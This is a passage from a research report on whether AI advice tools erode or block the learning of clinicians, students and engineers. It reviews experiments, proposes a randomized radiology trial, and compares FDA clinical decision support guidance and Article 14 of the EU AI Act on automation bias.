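The researchers tested each form of help in a separate experiment, so they did not randomly assign people between them. The first experiment used mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid workers, but a replication of the third with volunteers gave the same pattern, so recruitment is unlikely to explain the difference in results. The screen also drew attention to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others. The final test came within minutes. The simulated AI was always right, but people who have to infer an answer from a wrong explanation might learn the error thoroughly.

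The result may also be hard to apply to medical images. People can reuse a fact such as "avocados are high in fat", but a heatmap shows only where a classifier found evidence, not what the evidence means. A radiology version would need statements such as "the lung has lost volume, which favours atelectasis".

### Help designed to teach

A recommendation doesn't always prevent learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Participants made five choices alone, 14 with an AI's help and five more alone. Some saw an ordinary explanation of the AI's recommendation, while others saw a contrastive one, which compared the recommendation with the answer most people would give. For example, a participant might read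 that many people would choose resistance training, but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

On the final choices, people who had seen contrastive explanations were right 47% of the time, significantly more often than those who had seen ordinary explanations (39%) or had no AI (32%). But the group without AI had been right 31% of the time during practice, so it seems to have learned almost nothing from practising unaided. A group that practised with good feedback would have been a harder comparison.

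The explanations in the meal experiments also contrasted the two options, yet people didn't learn from them when a recommendation was present. In the exercise experiment, naming a mistake that people were likely to make may have been what helped. When the comparison used a randomly chosen alternative, the score was 41%, but the difference from 47% was only marginally significant.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. People followed about 58% of the AI's wrong recommendations with either kind of explanation. People can therefore learn well from a display and still make commission errors. How competent people felt was also unrelated to how much they had learned, so a trainee's own sense of progress is a poor way to detect never-skilling.

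Designers could also vary the kind of help from case to case. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used records of earlier sessions to train a program that chooses which kind to show, with either accuracy or learning as its goal. In a hospital, such a program might give a trainee only an explanation on a practice film, but a full recommendation when a patient is waiting.

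### Trainees who read medical images

The most direct test with trainees comes from dentistry. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) gave 82 students a one-hour lesson on judging the depth of tooth decay in X-rays. A randomly chosen half saw each X-ray in the lesson both with and without an AI program's coloured marks. The next day, the students judged 60 tooth surfaces in new X-rays without AI.

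| Group | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted lesson | 30.0 of 60 | 27.7 of 60 |
| Conventional lesson | 28.8 of 60 | 27.4 of 60 |

The groups did not differ significantly, and the researchers conclude that AI training did not impair independent reading. The evidence for this is weak because neither group improved, so the conventional lesson produced no measurable learning that the AI could have prevented. The confidence interval is also consistent with the AI group doing as much as 4.7 surfaces worse, or about 8 percentage points.

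The paper also says AI training improved efficiency, partly because the students who received it finished the final test three minutes sooner, but they had already been 2.6 minutes faster before the lesson. When members of the expert panel that set the answer key disagreed, they consulted the same AI program's marks, which could have given students trained with those marks an advantage on borderline lesions.

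Other trials have found benefits. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes an experiment in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. The average score was 52 after computer-aided learning, 54 after expert teaching and 38 after self-study, but each average presumably comes from about four people. The scoping review reports that AI-based training helped medical students recognise hip fractures but made no significant difference for chest X-rays. The students learning to recognise hip fractures practised on 100 cases and those learning to read chest X-rays on 15, and recognising a fracture is simpler than checking for a list of possible chest findings.

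In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) compared how eight radiology residents read 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request and with AI always present. This comparison can show which arrangement works best while it is in use, but not what the residents retain afterwards.

In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees who had practised robotic suturing with a visual guide outperformed the control group in later tests without it. The guide showed them how an expert moves, whereas a classifier that displays only "pneumonia" gives a trainee an answer but no method for reaching it.

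Average scores can also hide mis-skilling, because a trainee may improve on most films while learning one of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier labels old scars as pneumonia, for example, researchers would have to include scars in the unaided test and check whether trainees who learned with the classifier call them pneumonia more often than trainees who learned without it. Greengrass notes that mis-skilling can happen at any career stage, since an experienced doctor may be a beginner with an unusual disease.

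### Software engineers and students with chatbots

Some of the clearest evidence of reduced learning comes from studies of AI assistants that write text or code. In an experiment for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

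Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% for engineers who had used AI and 67% for those who had not. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is large and statistically significant by either figure. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the engineers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them themselves.

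The way people used the assistant also seemed to matter.

| Use of the assistant | Engineers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Relied on it more as they went on | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions | 2 | 86% |

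The engineers chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better or keener learners. The scores are also very uncertain because each row covers only two to seven people.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes similar results from a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised performance during practice by 48% but lowered it by 17% on a later exam without AI. *Verification Learning Theory* adds that a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this drop.

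In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI that the researchers then removed without warning. The AI group did worse on three further problems and persisted less. People could skip a problem without penalty, so part of the harm may have come from people trying less hard after losing a convenient tool.

Some experiments found no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign of it, and found that some of the gains from AI carried over to questions answered without it. The paper does not call this learning, because the questions concerned the same task and came immediately afterwards. Trattner also cites a decision-making experiment by Karny and colleagues that detected neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit.

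People can learn less when the help supplies the answer, and this probably applies to classifiers too. The weakness in finding errors is also relevant, because a radiologist needs to catch the classifier's mistakes.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to classifiers. Like the accountants' software, an assistant that writes a program can do the entire task, while a radiologist given a classifier's label still practises most of hers. On the other hand, the engineers could ask the assistant to explain itself, which people usually can't do with a classifier. The experiment also tested engineers learning a new library, so it is evidence about never-skilling, not about whether specialists lose skills they already have.

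### Two hypotheses about visible uncertainty

Showing uncertainty could preserve experts' skill by making them reason through doubtful cases, but it could also erode skill by teaching them to stop examining cases when the classifier's confidence is high. Both effects could occur in the same person.

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 films, of which 700 have high scores and 300 have middling ones. If she sees only the labels, she can't tell the groups apart, so she reads half of each carefully. The other rows show made-up effects of showing her the scores too.

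| Effect of showing scores | Careful readings, high scores | Careful readings, middling scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Doubt makes her reason | 350 | 270 | 620 |
| High scores make her stop looking | 140 | 150 | 290 |
| Both | 140 | 270 | 410 |

If both effects occur, she gets more practice on borderline films and less practice overall. The 120 extra careful readings of borderline films make up for a drop of at most 17 percentage points in the share of the other 700 that she reads carefully.

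The two hypotheses predict different results when the classifier is switched off. The next table compares people who trained with scores with people who trained with labels only. "Unflagged" films contain something important that the classifier missed, even though it gave a high score to the label it assigned. For example, a film might show obvious pneumonia, scored at 97%, and a small unmarked nodule in the other lung.

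| Films read unaided | If doubt makes people reason | If high scores make people stop looking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | No change | Little or no loss |
| Borderline | Better | Little or no loss |
| Unflagged | No change | Clearly worse |

Less practice should hardly affect her accuracy on easy films, which need little skill. She should do better on borderline films if seeing the classifier's uncertainty has given her more practice at telling similar diseases apart, though she could do slightly worse if she has looked closely at fewer normal lungs. Her accuracy should fall most on unflagged films, because to find the nodule she has to keep searching after she has seen the pneumonia. But this is a loss of skill only if she still stops early when no score is on the screen.

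The first hypothesis also depends on feedback. In the meal experiments, people learned much more when they read the reason for an answer than when they heard only whether they were right. A radiologist who thinks hard about a borderline film but never learns the diagnosis may maintain her skill without improving it.

The closest experiment so far is *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which 270 people judged from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 judgements alone, 40 with an AI that showed its confidence, and 40 more alone. The AI was correct 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged about 80%. People working alone were correct about 64% of the time.

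During the middle stage, people's average confidence in their own judgements moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer after the AI was gone. This effect was weaker when people were told after each judgement whether they were right. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly. Someone who is right 64% of the time but has learned to feel 80% sure is less likely to look again or ask a colleague. The result therefore gives the second hypothesis some support, although the study measured people's confidence and not how carefully they looked.

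Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so the results can't isolate the effect of showing it. Practice alone might explain some of the change in people's own confidence. Gajos and Mamykina named the effect of certainty information on engagement as an open question in 2022. There still seems to be no published experiment that varies the display of uncertainty and then measures unaided skill, though the literature is scattered and one could exist.

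### A trial that would answer the question

A trial could randomly assign radiology residents to three groups that read the same 50 recorded chest films each week for six months.

| Group | What residents see before deciding |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The film and the patient's records |
| Label | The same, plus the classifier's label |
| Label and score | The same, plus the label and a calibrated probability |

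All groups should see the confirmed diagnosis after each film, because otherwise the classifier's label would give two of the groups information that the unaided group lacked. The set should include films that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence, at about the rate a hospital would see them.

Every resident would read 180 new films without AI before the six months begin, and 180 more a week after they end. Each set would have 60 easy films, 60 borderline films and 60 from the unflagged category. Only half of the films in the unflagged category should contain the overlooked finding, so that residents can't score well by reporting it on every film. CT scans, laboratory tests or later follow-up should settle the diagnoses, especially on borderline films. A third test three months later, with no AI use in between, would show whether any loss persists.

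The two main outcomes would be the differences between the label group and the label-and-score group on borderline films and on unflagged films. The unaided group is needed to show whether the label caused any loss. If it didn't, the trial can't show that a score prevents one.

The number of residents needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) ÷ difference²

The 2.24 limits the chance of a false positive to 2.5% for each main outcome, or 5% across the two, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. SD is the spread of scores between people, and r is the correlation between a person's first and second scores. The dental trial gives rough values for both, with an SD of about 18.8 percentage points for its final scores and an r of about 0.64 implied by the reported changes. The table allows for 15% of residents dropping out.

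| Difference to detect | Needed per group | Enrolled per group | Total enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 159 | 188 | 564 |
| 8 points | 62 | 73 | 219 |
| 10 points | 40 | 48 | 144 |

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists, so a trial large enough to detect an 8-point difference seems feasible, though taking part for six months is a much larger commitment. Residents' scores may also vary less than dental students' scores. With an SD of 12 points, detecting a 5-point difference would take 65 residents per group instead of 159.

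The residents would have to take the tests under supervision, because about 35% and 25% of participants in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies broke the rules by using AI. Residents may also use AI in their ordinary work, which would make the groups more alike. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their consent, to independent tests of skill. Such records could show how much AI each resident used outside the trial.

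Researchers should also record how long residents spend on each film and where some of them look. If the label-and-score group did worse on unflagged films and had spent less time on films with high scores, that would support the second hypothesis but not prove it, because the trial randomizes the display but not the time residents spend looking.

The results may not apply to specialists. Greengrass describes the "expertise reversal effect", in which guidance that helps a beginner can hinder someone who already knows the subject. Practising radiologists would therefore need their own trial, or a separate and equally large set of groups in this one.

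## What regulators assume about lists of options and human review

Regulators have written rules for advisory software without results from trials like the one just described. In the United States, the makers of many medical devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. The European Union regulates medical AI partly through its AI Act. Both regulators rely on a clinician to review the software's advice, so they make assumptions about how clinicians behave.

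### Which software escapes device regulation in the United States

In December 2016, the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet to be excluded.

| Criterion | What the software must do | Examples |
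|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | X-rays, tissue slides and heart traces are excluded |
| 2 | Work with medical information | Symptoms, single test results, a radiologist's written report |
| 3 | Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Advice to patients doesn't qualify |
| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis of its advice, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | The software explains its inputs, method and testing |

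The first criterion excludes most medical classifiers described so far, including those for mammograms and colonoscopy. Offering several options makes no difference, because the FDA also classes software as a device if it produces a prioritised list of possible diagnoses from an image. The radiologist's chest X-ray classifier is therefore a device whether it shows "pneumonia" or "pneumonia or atelectasis".

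Lists of options matter for software that works from written records. For example, a program that suggests a diagnosis from the radiologist's report, the patient's symptoms and blood results could qualify for the exemption, but not if it also analysed the film. Of the tools in the earlier experiments, the one that searched children's records for signs of autism comes closest to this type.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by stating who should use the software and for which patients, and by describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the software show the professional any unknowns in the particular case, such as missing or unexpected data. That could help with a complex case if the software has an input for radiotherapy history and shows that it is missing, but not if the designers never included that input.

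Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably lacks the time to review its advice. A program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device even if it uses only written records. All of this is the FDA's interpretation of the law. The guidance isn't binding, and makers can use any other approach that satisfies the statute.

### From a list in 2022 to a single recommendation in 2026

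The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) interpreted the third criterion as requiring software to offer options. The agency argued that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one specific answer than when it gives "a list of options or complete information". It also argued that urgency increases the bias, because the user has no time to consider anything else. Software that named a single diagnosis or supported an urgent decision therefore failed the criterion.

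The FDA also counted a risk probability for a specific disease as a single answer. A program that reported "pneumonia, 58%" from a patient's records would have failed, while one that listed "pneumonia or atelectasis" could have passed. The 2022 policy favoured one way of showing uncertainty over another, although the only source it cited on automation bias was a 2004 conference paper on time-critical decisions.

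The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January.

| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk probability | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA tolerates some, such as long-term risk of heart disease |
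| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Claim that single answers increase automation bias | Present | Absent |
| Claim that urgency increases automation bias | Present | Present |

One of the FDA's new examples is a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. It may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", and several otherwise. Under this policy, a program that rated pneumonia and atelectasis as similarly likely would still have to show both.

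Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device when the FDA tolerates it, and the agency could enforce the rules again without a new law. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of webinar slides by the FDA's Faruq and Deoras (2026), describes the tolerated examples as meeting every non-device criterion except the third. The law firm Cooley therefore slightly overstates the change in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* when it writes that such software can now count as a non-device.

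Law firms also disagree about what happened to the FDA's discussion of automation bias. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the FDA removed it, and Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a similar removal. Cooley, however, reports that the FDA moved it to the fourth criterion, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* describes automation bias as a continuing concern.

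The guidance itself supports the second pair. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA still defines automation bias, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission, and warns about urgency. It also considers how much of the task the software automates. But it has dropped the sentence comparing single answers with lists, which was its only stated reason for thinking that lists protect people.

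### The case for the 2026 change

The 2022 policy had a weak basis in the statute. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) objected that Congress never wrote the conditions the FDA had added to the third criterion. The statute does refer to "recommendations" in the plural, but that is weak support for requiring several options for each patient.

Requiring a list can also force artificial choices. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic that is right for 98 of 100 patients. To offer a list, its maker adds a second antibiotic, which is right for the other two. If doctors choose the second drug for those two patients but also for five of the 98, the list prevents two mistakes and causes five. Similarly, in the image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people did worse on easy images when they saw a set of labels than when they saw a single one.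 The argument doesn't apply to borderline cases, where more than one option is appropriate, and the tolerance in the 2026 policy doesn't cover them.

Cooley adds that the FDA has relied on a single article from 2004. This is a fair criticism of the FDA's citations, but there is newer evidence that wrong advice harms experts' decisions. Cooley also says that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. That doesn't show that urgency is harmless, since a doctor who is used to deciding quickly can still check less when software gives her an answer.

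The change also lets more software show a probability without FDA review. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented it mainly as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation, according to Arnold & Porter. Sheppard Mullin expects companies to bring products to market faster and at lower cost, which would help patients if the products are good.

### The case against it

The policy depends on someone judging that only one option is clinically appropriate. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA gives examples but no definition, and the National Law Review notes that the agency doesn't explain how it will make this judgement. In practice, the maker has to judge first, because the FDA doesn't intend to require a review before the product goes on sale.

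A program can also show a single option with high confidence because it lacks the fact that would suggest another. For the woman with the old radiation scar, a program whose inputs left out her radiotherapy might rate every other diagnosis as highly improbable and show only "pneumonia". The tolerance then applies to the kind of confident wrong advice that misled people most in the logic-puzzle experiment. But the old policy might not have protected her either, since a list from the same program could have left out the scar.

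DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a personal blog, agrees that clinicians should understand why software recommends something, but warns that the quality of explanations will vary and that more decision logic will now run without FDA oversight. The FDA has asked makers to make explanations more usable by putting the most relevant information first and not overloading the reader. A maker that doesn't submit its product for review has to judge for itself whether it has done this well.

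The FDA also published the change without first inviting public comment, and Arnold & Porter suggests that opponents might challenge it in court for that reason. Commenters could have pointed out that dropping the earlier claim about lists, which had little evidence behind it, doesn't show that single recommendations are safe. The FDA cites no new study of the question.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

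The EU's AI Act doesn't ask for a list. It imposes duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on human oversight. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must enable the people who oversee them to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
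- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system.

A confidence score might help an overseer interpret the output, but the article doesn't require one. A provider has to make it possible for a radiologist to remain aware of automation bias, perhaps through a warning or training, but doesn't have to show that she follows fewer wrong labels as a result.

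Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the AI Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the provider can warn a radiologist about over-reliance, but her hospital decides how many films she has to read in an hour. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm each identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The article contains no such rule for medical diagnoses.

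These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

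Medical classifiers may never come under Article 14. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that AI medical devices remain in the high-risk class for now, but the Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate them mainly through the EU's device laws. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, this would exempt the devices from the high-risk requirements, although the Commission could later restore some of those requirements. Many companies argue that the overlapping rules raise costs and delay patients' access to new products.

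### The assumptions and how to test them

Each rule makes sense only if a factual claim about clinicians or software is true.

| Rule | Assumption | Study that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA 2022, criterion 3 | People defer less to a list than to a single answer | Randomly assign experts to see one answer or a list from the same software |
| FDA 2026, single recommendations | When the software shows one option, the others really are improbable | Compare its single recommendations with later confirmed diagnoses |
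| FDA, criterion 4 | Experts can review the basis of the advice in the time they have | Vary the time available and plant errors that a review would expose |
| Article 14, awareness | Experts who are aware of automation bias resist it better | Randomly assign experts to training on automation bias or on something else |
| FDA, criterion 4, and Article 14, overriding | Reviewers keep the skill to recognise wrong advice | Test experts unaided before and after months of use, with a comparison group |

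A study of lists should separate cases where the list contains the right answer from cases where it doesn't. It also needs a third group that sees a single answer with full supporting information, because the FDA's 2022 argument treated "complete information" as an alternative to a list. If that group did as well as the list group, the protection would not come from the number of options.

To check single recommendations, researchers could use past records without involving any clinicians. They would have to report patients with complicated histories separately.

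Whether doctors can review the basis of each recommendation depends on their workload. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends five minutes per patient on this review needs an hour and 40 minutes a day. The FDA says some makers may need to run usability tests, but a test in a quiet room can show only that doctors can find the information. A better study would record whether doctors open it during a normal clinic, and whether those who do notice planted errors. The pathology experiment with a ten-second countdown tested the effect of time pressure, but not whether experts had time to examine the reasons for the advice.

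A study of awareness training should test experts some weeks afterward, because the effect of a warning may fade. It should also count how often they reject correct advice. Skitka's flight experiment can't show whether a warning helps, because all the students who used the aid had heard that it could fail.

The last assumption concerns two of an expert's skills, reaching her own diagnosis and finding the flaw in an explanation from the software. A doctor could keep the first skill but get worse at the second, for example because she has read hundreds of sound explanations and now skims them. Researchers should therefore test experts both on cases without advice and on cases where the software gives a wrong recommendation with its full explanation. Neither the FDA's recommendations on the fourth criterion nor Article 14 calls for measuring either skill.
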